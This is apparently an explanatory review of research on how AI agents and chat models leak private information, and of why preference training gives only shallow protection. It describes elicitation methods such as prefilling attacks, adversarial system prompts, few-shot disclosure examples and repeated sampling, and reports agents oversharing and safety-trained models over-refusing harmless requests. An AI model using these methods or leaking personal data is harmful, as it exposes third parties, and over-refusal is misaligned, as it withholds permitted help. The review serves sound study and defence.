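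*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test, covers 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one case, a recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a manager an update about a job candidate. The agent found the candidate's background check and included sensitive details that the manager didn't need. Across 12 combinations of model and agent framework, the share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks in one framework and 45.0% in another, so a model's training determines only part of what an agent discloses.

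Both tests consist of cases that models find hard, so they are better evidence of differences between agents, and between kinds of information, than of how often agents leak in real use. Goel and Gurevych used a search procedure that favoured scenarios in which other models had completed the task and leaked, and they warn against reading the absolute rates as estimates for deployed agents. Guo and colleagues reworded their tasks to make oversharing more tempting, without requesting the protected information, and kept only those on which a preliminary agent had leaked.

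Agents in the second test leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences they were supposed to protect and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 29.4% of the social security numbers and 17.1% of the credit card details. This pattern would be expected if training had mainly taught models to recognise well-known types of private data. A model can learn a nearly universal rule against sharing credit card numbers, because they almost never belong in a message to a colleague, but whether to mention someone's hotel booking depends on who is reading. However, the experiment didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show that training produced the pattern.

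Other tests found lower but still substantial rates. *CI-Work* (2026), which simulates office work, found violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes converting PrivacyLens, a standard test based on written scenarios, into a live test in which the agent used real software tools. In the live version, leakage by OpenAI's o3 rose from 17.4% to 24.3% with two tools and from 22.6% to 28.6% with three. Tests that only ask a model to draft its final message may therefore understate how much an agent discloses.

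Low disclosure rates can also rise with use. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes results from CIMemories, a test of assistants that remember facts about their users. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. The model leaked different facts on different runs. In the test by Guo and colleagues, five attempts at each task raised the share of tasks with a leak from 32.5% to 46.0% for the agent that leaked least. Nobody in these experiments was trying to obtain sensitive information, but a user who asks for a new draft gives the model another chance to disclose it.

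### Private data in the reasoning

Many current models write out their working in a reasoning trace before they answer. Some services show the trace to the user, while others hide or summarise it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep private data out of it. They invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, such as age and health conditions, and placed a model in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table on the person's behalf. Each of the 4,160 prompts concerned one detail, and the model had to decide whether to share it. They instructed the model to use placeholders for personal data in its reasoning.

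The eight reasoning models largely did not follow this instruction. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the traces contained private data. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in about 5% of its traces, and the others did so in roughly 1% or fewer. A trace discloses private data only if someone reads it, but the models sometimes continued their reasoning in the answer. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give the user's age, then resumed reasoning in the answer and stated the age there.

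When the researchers forced three models to reason for about 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of their answers rose by an average of 9.85 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data also rose, by 12.35 points. Two of the models also became less willing to share details that the task required, so part of the improvement in their answers came from general caution rather than better judgement.

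*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same split with confidential records about third parties. In four families of reasoning models, between 3% and 49% of replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Switching on Qwen3 8B's reasoning mode reduced leaks in its answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then exposed a record in the reasoning, the answer or both. The test deliberately pressured the models, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but they show that a privacy score based only on final answers can improve while the total amount of exposed information grows.

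### Training aimed at contextual privacy

Most of the models in these tests had gone through general alignment training, which may have included few examples of an agent deciding what to tell whom. Training on that decision might do much better. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with about 700 synthetic examples. GPT-4 wrote each one as a task together with a mixture of personal details, and marked which details the task required and which the assistant should withhold. The model in training had to reason about each detail before answering. Its answer then received the score

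$$R=\frac{\text{required keywords included}}{\text{all required keywords}}-\frac{\text{restricted keywords included}}{\text{all restricted keywords}}$$

or −1 if it didn't follow the prescribed format. An answer that includes everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that includes nothing also scores 0. The only way to reach the maximum of 1 is to include every required detail and no restricted one, so neither oversharing nor blanket refusal pays. Because an automatic check supplies the reward, this is a form of RLVR rather than RLHF.

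The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which includes the study, gives results for six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On the researchers' own test examples, the share of answers from Qwen2.5 7B that contained no restricted detail rose from 46.9% to 75.0%. The share that also contained every required detail rose from 29.7% to 48.4%. All six models improved on both measures.

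The benefit partly carried over to PrivacyLens, whose scenarios are longer and involve software tools. According to Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, leakage fell from 50.3% to 33.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 52.9% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 47.9% to 31.1% for Mistral 7B. It stayed at about 18% for Llama 3.1 8B, although it fell among that model's helpful answers. After training, three of the four models still leaked in about a third of cases.

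The keyword check can miss a secret disclosed in other words, and Lan and colleagues themselves call the reward coarse. The check also covers only the final answer, so the model can write restricted details in its reasoning without penalty. The method even includes an instruction to discuss each one there. This training therefore does not protect against the leaks that Green and colleagues measured in reasoning traces.

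*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the keywords with human judgement. In the study, 599 people compared pairs of messages written by agents, marked leaks and missing information, and explained their choices. The researchers used these judgements to train models in two ways. The first, which closely resembles standard RLHF, used a reward model trained on the comparisons and the leak labels. The second gave an untrained judge model the human comments on two earlier answers to the same task and had it use them to compare new answers. The researchers also trained the same models with the keyword reward of Lan and colleagues. The table shows the results for two of the three models on 200 held-out scenarios.

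| Model and reward | Leaks | Omits needed information | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Keyword reward | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Judge with human comments | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
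| Judge with human comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

All three rewards reduced leakage considerably, so reinforcement learning can teach a model to leak less of the information it needs for its work. The version closest to RLHF did so partly by making the models leave out more of what the recipient needed, because its reward model was trained on labels for leaks but not for omissions, which were too sparse to use. The judge with human comments best balanced preventing leaks with including necessary information, perhaps because the comments explained what mattered in each scenario.

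Its advantage over the keyword reward may arise partly because the test scenarios came from the same source as its training data, while the keyword method used its own examples. However, Tamber and colleagues report that their models also improved on PrivacyLens and CIMemories.

Larger commercial models did better on the same scenarios without this training, but GPT-5.5 still leaked in 23.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41.4%. Telling them to take care with privacy reduced the rates to 14.5%, 22.8% and 30.3%. These scenarios were again ones in which other models had leaked, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

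Prompting can sometimes achieve as much as training. Microsoft reports that a prompt called PrivacyChecker, which makes the model list each flow of information and decide whether to allow it, cut GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.06% to 8.32%. *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi et al., 2025) also reports strong results from prompting leading models to reason about contextual integrity when filling in forms, where the possible disclosures are easier to list. Large models therefore seem to have much of the necessary judgement already, and they apply it more consistently when made to check each disclosure.

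Disagreement between people limits how well any of these methods can work. Two annotators in the PrivacyAlign study agreed on whether a message leaked sensitive information only 78.4% of the time, so even a perfect copy of one person's judgement would look wrong to another in about one case in five. The training may also not last. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that later fine-tuning on harmless data can severely damage contextual privacy.

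## Why a low average rate does not protect against a chosen prompt

Disclosure rates in ordinary use are averages over many requests. Suppose a model reveals a private email address in 7% of its answers to one kind of prompt, and only one request in 100,000 is of that kind. Those prompts add 0.7 disclosures per million requests to the average, which a developer would hardly notice. But someone who wants the address can send only prompts of that kind. If each try has an independent 7% chance of revealing the address, they have a 77% chance of seeing it within 20 tries.

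RLHF's objective also averages the reward over the prompts in the training collection. The disclosure rate can stay high on a particular prompt because training never covered it, because its wording brings back behaviour that training made rare, or because training changed little beyond the first few words of the answer. Most of the evidence concerns refusals of harmful instructions rather than of requests for personal data, so applying it to a memorised address is partly an inference.

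### Prompts that training did not cover

In the earlier landlord letter example, a reward gap of 1 and a KL penalty weight of 0.1 cut the disclosure rate from 1% to about 1 in 2.2 million. That gap came from a prompt on which the reward model scored the letter without the address clearly higher. On a prompt unlike any the labelers saw, the reward model may score the two answers equally, or score the one that does what the user asked slightly higher. By the same formula, RLHF would then leave the disclosure rate unchanged or raise it.

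| Reward model's preference | Odds of disclosure multiplied by | Disclosure rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding, by 1 | 1/22,026 | about 1 in 2.2 million |
| None | 1 | 1% |
| Disclosing, by 0.2 | 7.4 | about 7% |

A preference of 0.2 is tiny. On the log-odds scale of InstructGPT's reward model, it means that labelers would choose the disclosing answer about 55% of the time. The formula magnifies this error just as it magnified the correct preference, and a weaker KL penalty magnifies it further. Lowering the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the rate to about 36%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the reward a model actually achieves falls further short of the ideal as the reward model's errors grow and the penalty shrinks. According to the same paper, combining several reward models helps, but not if they share their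 errors. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons would probably make the same mistakes about privacy.

Public preference data gives some reason to expect errors in favour of compliance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the safety of answers in two popular preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the "chosen" answers were unsafe, because the label meant only that the answer was the safer of two. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the "rejected" answers were safe. Labellers had often rejected them for being unhelpful, so the rejected answer was frequently the safer one. When a user asks for someone's address, the answer that contains it is more helpful in the narrow sense of giving the user what they asked for.

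Kumar and colleagues then measured how well training works for types of harm that are rare in the training data. They removed the faulty pairs and used DPO to train three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, starting from versions without their built-in refusals. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the test prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers called a type of harm under-represented if less than 5% of the training prompts involved it. Together, these types accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. After standard DPO, the models still gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the prompts involving under-represented types, compared with 16.5% of the others.

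Training therefore generalised well to types of request that were rare in its data, but less reliably than to familiar ones. Some of the difference might arise because certain harms are harder to recognise, whatever their share of the data. Developers can also sometimes improve coverage without new data. The researchers' method, Staged-Competence, uses the same comparisons but starts with the easier ones and resets the reference model after each of three stages. It reduced the two rates to 7.5% and 4.4%.

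Resetting the reference model lets the model move further from its starting point in total, so part of this gain may come from an effectively weaker KL penalty. That can't explain all of it, because a version that introduced harder examples gradually but never reset the reference model still achieved a reduction of 9.7 percentage points across the benchmarks, compared with 13.6 for the full method.

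### A prompt as evidence

Even a prompt that resembles the training data can change what a model is likely to say next. A base model learns from many kinds of text and infers from the preceding words which kind it is continuing. A few lines of a recipe make more of the recipe likely, and several rows of a staff directory make another name and email address likely.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a theory called Behavior Expectation Bounds. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and define a model's behaviour as the average score of the sentences it produces. They then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

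$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The component *P*₋ behaves badly, *P*₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read a prompt. For disclosure, *P*₋ could stand for text that gives out private contact details freely. Alignment makes α small. When the model reads a prompt *s*, the weights change according to Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\alpha(s)}{1-\alpha(s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

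If the prompt is a thousand times more probable under the bad component than under the good one, the odds of the bad component rise a thousandfold. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from *P*₋ adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of these odds, however much text came before it. β measures how easy the two components are to distinguish and is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

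Their main theorem concerns a bad component that has some positive weight, stays distinguishable in this way, and scores no higher than a negative number γ after every prompt. It states that some prompt will then bring the whole model's average score down to γ, or as close to it as one likes. To come within ε of γ, the prompt needs no more than about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

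sentences. The important feature is the logarithm of α, which a simpler calculation makes easier to see. If every sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by exactly *e*^β, the two components reach even odds after

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\big((1-\alpha)/\alpha\big)}{\beta}$$

sentences. Take β = 1. With α at 1 in 100, *n* is ln 99, or about 5. With α at 1 in a million, *n* is about 14. Alignment has made the behaviour 10,000 times rarer in the absence of a prompt, but someone who chooses the prompt needs only nine more sentences. Training has to divide the odds by a large factor, while each sentence of the prompt multiplies them back up.

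The paper extends the result to several common safeguards. A fixed instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Releasing only the best of n sampled answers adds log(n)/β sentences to the required prompt, which is fewer than five when n = 100 and β = 1. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to supply enough text to outweigh them.

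Wolf and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way using Llama 2 13B Chat, an aligned model from Meta. They couldn't isolate a bad component inside it, so they fine-tuned a copy to express a bad trait as a stand-in. As the chat model read more text from the copy, its predictions moved towards the copy's, and its behaviour turned bad after about three sentences. For traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated that α was between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion, and β between 5 and 20. The tiny starting weights (α) gave little protection because β was so large.

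RLHF may itself contribute to this vulnerability. The estimated β in the pretrained model was about a fifth of that in the aligned one, for both traits tested. Alignment may therefore make bad behaviour rarer (lower α) and also easier to tell apart from good behaviour (higher β). If it cut α from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million while raising β from 0.2 to 1, the number of sentences needed for even odds of bad behaviour would fall from 23 to 14. Wolf and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, and in practice their pretrained model misbehaved with little prompting.

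### Objections to the theorem

The theorem shows that a prompt exists, but not that it is easy to find. The proof builds the prompt by sampling text from *P*₋, and nobody has direct access to that component. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this but give a stronger theorem, which shows that most sufficiently long samples from *P*₋ will work if the evidence per sentence doesn't vary too much. Their experiment also shows that a rough substitute for *P*₋ can be good enough.

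This reply is more convincing for general traits than for particular facts. One can train a stand-in to be disagreeable without knowing anything about the model's training data. But a prompt that gets a model to give out addresses may only get it to invent them. Whether it gives a named person's real address depends on what it memorised, which the theorem does not cover.

The mixture assumption is also open to question. The theorem requires components that remain distinguishable as the prompt grows, and not every way of splitting a distribution provides them. Wolf and colleagues point out that training text comes from sources that behave differently, and they found that Llama models' internal representations of good and bad statements form separate clusters. They also proved a version of the theorem for components that become harder to tell apart as the prompt gets longer. But a developer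 can train a chat model to treat suspicious text as a reason to refuse rather than as a sample of the text it should continue, which would weaken or reverse the update in Bayes' rule.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, separately test whether models update like this. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They derived a formula that treats it as Bayesian updating, with a prior probability for each task and a rate at which examples change that probability. On GPT-2 models of several sizes, the formula was as accurate as existing ones. On instruction-tuned models, it accurately predicted when a prompt with many examples would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. Arora and colleagues conclude that this helps explain why post-training does so little to make models safer. Their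 results support the conditioning mechanism even if the division into one good and one bad component is too simple.

The theorem does not apply if α is zero, but preference training alone can't be expected to make it zero because it only rescales probabilities. Wolf and colleagues note that a very small α could still provide enough protection if the developer also limits prompt length. In the simplified calculation with β = 1, a limit of 20 sentences would keep the bad component's probability below 50% if α were under about 1 in 485 million. With β = 5, α would have to be under 1 in 10⁴³. Few developers could impose such a limit, since modern assistants accept book-length documents.

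### Why the opening of an answer matters

Refusals have a more specific weakness, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call *shallow* safety alignment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they found that alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer.

In a test on 330 harmful instructions, the aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B began about 96% of their answers with one of a few stock refusals, such as "I cannot". The base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. Starting their answers with the most effective of these refusals cut the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models already usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so alignment can make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

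To check whether aligned models work this way, the researchers compared the aligned and base models' predictions, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted roughly the same next words as the base model. Llama 2 7B Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when an answer already contained five harmful tokens, and in 57.0% when it contained 40.

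Alignment can give a model a very low average disclosure rate just by making the opening of a disclosing answer unlikely, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a base model, asked for a woman's email address, begins to supply it half the time and then gets it right 40% of the time, so it discloses the address in 20% of its answers. If alignment cuts the probability of that opening to one in a million and changes nothing else, the disclosure rate drops to 1 in 2.5 million. The probability of the correct address after that opening is still 40%, so anything that produces the opening, including chance when someone samples many answers, brings back most of the original risk.

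This account applies best to direct requests, which the model either refuses or complies with. It applies less well to the landlord letter, which the model should write without the stranger's address. Because refusing is not the right response there, any protection for the address has to take effect while the model is writing the letter.

### Why training changes mostly the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, who don't write answers that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the model writes. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the later text that the reward model could penalise.

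Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that the objective would lead to shallow alignment even without this shortage of examples. Let *h_t* be the expected harm of an answer given its first *t* tokens. Young proves that the choice of token *t* contributes the following to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights:

$$G_t=\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

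Here θ is the model's weights, *y_t* is the token and *y_{<t}* is the tokens before it. The covariance measures whether the tokens that training could make more likely are also those that lead to more harm. If the first *k* tokens fully determine whether the answer counts as harmful, later tokens can't change *h_t*, so the covariance at their positions is zero and those positions receive no training signal. Young calls *k* the harm horizon.

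The exact solution of the RLHF objective leads to the same conclusion. If two answers share an opening and receive the same reward, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. A different reward could change that, but more data or longer training wouldn't. If the reward model penalises every answer that starts to comply, the horizon, which is the point up to which training can affect the text, lies near the beginning. If it penalises an answer only when a real address appears, the horizon lies at the address, whenever the model gets that far.

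Reward models may score an answer mainly on its opening. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), reports that the features distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones are often concentrated in the early tokens.

Two other explanations focus on how training proceeds rather than on where it should end up. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the model learns little from later refusal tokens because the base model already predicts them confidently. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, both in refusals and in harmful answers. This gives their intuition some support, but their proof assumes that the probability approaches 1. They measured averages of around 0.5, and at that level their bound is too loose to imply that the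 gradient weakens.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens along the answer, partly because early tokens influence everything that follows. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on. They treat shallow alignment as unfinished learning that further training can complete, whereas Young treats it as the best solution to the standard objective.

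Measurements by Kumar and colleagues suggest that the strictest version of Young's claim doesn't hold for DPO. At positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of each token by an average of 3.3, or a factor of about 27 in probability. DPO trains on the rejected answers, whereas Young's gradient describes answers sampled from the model. Young also notes that the theorem describes where training applies pressure, not every change in behaviour. All positions share the same weights, so a change made for the opening can alter later predictions by accident, though not in a way that tracks harm.

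### Training that reaches further into the answer

If shallow alignment results from particular training data and objectives, changing them should produce deeper alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. This made the model differ much more from the base model at later tokens. The table compares their results with two other attempts to extend alignment, by the success rate of prefilling attacks, in which the attacker controls the start of the answer.

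| Method | Model | Standard version | Deeper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples (Qi, Panda and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Staged-Competence (Kumar and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Penalty on tokens the base model favours (Bach and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.5% | 0.2% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods, but in each case the model became much harder to mislead from the opening alone. Usefulness declined only slightly. In the first experiment, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

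Protection against other classes of attack improved unevenly. Training on the recovery examples cut the success rate of attacks that vary the sampling settings from 84.3% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 54.9% to 11.3% on another. Attacks that add automatically optimised text to the prompt still succeeded 19.0% of the time on one benchmark, down from 65.6%, and 18.4% on another, down from 36.5%. The training examples contained no prompts of that kind, so the same coverage problem may explain why these attacks still worked.

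The penalty in the last row works during generation and requires the base model to run alongside the aligned one, which adds computation to every reply. To avoid this, Bach and colleagues developed a training method that builds the penalty into the weights, and report that it reduced attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models. The tokens the base model favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful content, so deeper alignment seems to involve a broad change in how the model writes.

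Young derives a more general remedy, in which the developer adds a penalty whenever the model, partway through a harmful answer, fails to start turning back. Beyond the harm horizon, the ideal solution raises the log-odds of turning back at position *t* by μγ^(*t*−1), where μ is the strength of the penalty and γ controls how quickly it fades along the answer. With μ = 5 and no fading (γ = 1), a 1% chance of turning back becomes 60% at every position. With γ = 0.95, it is only about 1.9% by the 41st token. Less fading gives deeper protection but moves the model further from the base model, which may reduce its fluency or knowledge. Young also warns that stopping mid-sentence can be worse than finishing an answer and adding context. For an email address, stopping late does little good because the harm is done once the address is complete.

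Developers may be able to use a model's internal states to stop a harmful answer at any point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined these states partway through answers and found that a simple classifier could distinguish harmful answers more easily as they grew longer. The classifier worked best when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much less well on the states at the answer's own words. The experiments covered harmful content in general, and a model's internal states might not mark a private address as harmful if nothing around it looks suspicious.

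Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, take the opposite approach and use the shallowness. They reason that if the first words determine the rest of an answer, the safety decision should go there. Their models assess what the user wants, then state whether they will comply or refuse, before replying. The researchers trained this decision with reinforcement learning on conversations whose nature they knew in advance, so an automatic check could supply the reward. Across five tests of harmful requests spread over several turns, the average share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B.

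The improvement was uneven. The trained Llama model still gave unsafe answers in 41.5% of cases on a benchmark of attacks absent from training, but failed in only 1.2% of cases on the test closest to its training data. Both models also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. On one test of such requests, refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. A privacy safeguard with the same fault would withhold an estate agent's office number as well as a private person's number.

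## What aligned models disclose when someone tries to get it

If preference training mainly changes how a model responds to familiar prompts, an aligned model should do much better than a base model in ordinary use but lose most of that advantage when someone chooses prompts to make it fail. Researchers first tested this by giving the same model both kinds of prompt and measuring toxic text, meaning rude or hateful language, because software can score it automatically. These tests compare ordinary and adversarial conditions more directly than most privacy studies do, although toxic text isn't sensitive content and the models are several generations old.

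### Early tests with toxic text

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. They drew 5,000 openings, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic, and had the models continue them under three conditions. An automatic classifier scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores for the largest models, including a version of InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF.

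| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. It improved when told to be respectful, but supervised fine-tuning alone produced nearly all of that improvement. When told to be biased, InstructGPT became much more toxic than GPT-3. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning did not, so the increase came from the reinforcement learning stage, which apparently made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

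This result fits OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI trained its later chat models to refuse some requests. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested two of these models, the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model continued 1,200 openings that readily provoke toxic continuations and 1,200 harmless ones, 25 times per opening. An opening counted against the model if any of the 25 continuations was toxic.

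The researchers also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. They used an ordinary version and an adversarial one designed to cancel the model's safety training.

| Model and system prompt | Provocative openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version), none | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 31% | 0.3% |
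| GPT-3.5, adversarial | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4, adversarial | 100% | 100% |

With the ordinary system prompt, both chat models were much safer than GPT-3. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, GPT-3.5's rate of 1.2% over 25 tries would mean about one toxic continuation in 2,000. The adversarial prompt removed this advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that the chat models then did worse than GPT-3 on harmless openings, but GPT-3 hadn't received the adversarial prompt, so the models were compared under different conditions. GPT-4 was slightly more toxic than GPT-3.5 under the adversarial prompt, and the researchers suggest this is because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

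The good results under ordinary conditions can't be attributed to RLHF alone. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also gone through instruction tuning, and GPT-4 was a larger model with different pretraining. Base models can also produce little toxic text when nothing provokes it. Unprompted text from Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters, had low average toxicity, slightly below that of its training data.

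*RealToxicityPrompts* reports worse results for five earlier base models because it measured the most toxic of many outputs instead of the average. For all five, the most toxic of 100 unprompted samples typically scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for toxic text. The two findings are compatible because one toxic passage in 100 samples barely changes the average.

### Private details in the conversation

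Li and colleagues compared how models disclosed private information before and after alignment training. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from about 100,000 comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then applied either RLHF or DPO.

Their privacy test used 1,800 prompts, 100 for each of 18 types of personal information. A typical prompt contained an instruction that phone numbers were private and should not be revealed, a list of several people's numbers, and a direct request for one of them.

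Leakage rose by 12% after training, averaged over the four models and both methods. This appears to be a relative change, like the paper's other averages. If so, a model that leaked in 50% of cases before training would leak in about 56% afterwards. Most of the increase came from RLHF or DPO rather than the earlier fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues attribute the increase in leakage to the comparisons used in preference training. People who compare answers for helpfulness usually prefer the one that does what the user asked, so the model becomes more willing to comply with the latest request without learning why it should keep a phone number private. The researchers also estimated how much each training example contributed to leakage. In the two largest models, the average contribution was higher for preference training than for supervised fine-tuning, which is consistent with their explanation.

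The same dataset gave the models a clearer signal about toxicity. A classifier rated 8.6% of the rejected answers as highly toxic, compared with 5.7% of the preferred ones. RLHF and DPO therefore reduced toxicity slightly. This roughly cancelled a small increase from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, some of which were toxic. The dataset probably contained far fewer pairs in which the preferred answer withheld something the user had asked for.

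The results may not carry over to commercial assistants, because the models were small and the comparisons were not written to teach privacy. Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends, since earlier research found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy. But developers of large models can add training data about privacy. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a few hundred privacy comparisons made chosen identifiers much less likely, which suggests that the content of the data matters more here than the choice of RLHF or DPO.

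Not every failure in this test is clearly a privacy breach, since the user who asks for the phone number has just supplied it. The test measures whether a model follows a confidentiality instruction when a later request conflicts with it. But the same failure would harm customers if a company put their details in the system prompt and a stranger asked for them. Some of the increase might also come from greater competence, since a model that is better at answering questions will more often find the right number in a list.

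Wang and colleagues found better but uneven protection in OpenAI's larger models. GPT-4 generally guarded personal details mentioned in the conversation better than GPT-3.5, and both models resisted requests for social security numbers. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained the models specifically on such well-known categories. Protection also depended on small differences in wording. The models kept a secret told to them "in confidence" but revealed one told to them "confidentially".

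Both models had learned to withhold social security numbers from someone who simply asked. But when the prompt contained examples of an assistant giving out private information, they leaked every type of detail in the test, including social security numbers. The examples made disclosure look like the normal response, which matches the prediction that a prompt can act as evidence about what kind of text comes next. A good score on direct requests therefore can't replace a test of targeted elicitation.

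### Training data in ChatGPT

In those tests, the private information was in the prompt. The most detailed evidence on whether a commercial chat model discloses information stored in its weights comes from the 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They first adapted the standard attack on base models, which relies on a model's tendency to continue any text it receives. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens ChatGPT produced in response belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens.

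The researchers write that ChatGPT appeared 50 times more private than any earlier model, but the ratio depends heavily on the comparison. The copying rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a sibling model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, was about 43 times ChatGPT's. The rate of RedPajama 7B, an open base model, was about 70 times ChatGPT's. But the rate of the smallest OPT model they tested was only about one and a half times ChatGPT's, because that model was trained for fewer steps and had memorised less.

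There are two possible reasons for ChatGPT's low rate. The model may have learned to decline requests to reproduce text. It also answers in its own turn of a conversation, so an attacker can't give it the beginning of a document to continue. The chat format would make extraction harder even if nobody had trained the model to protect privacy.

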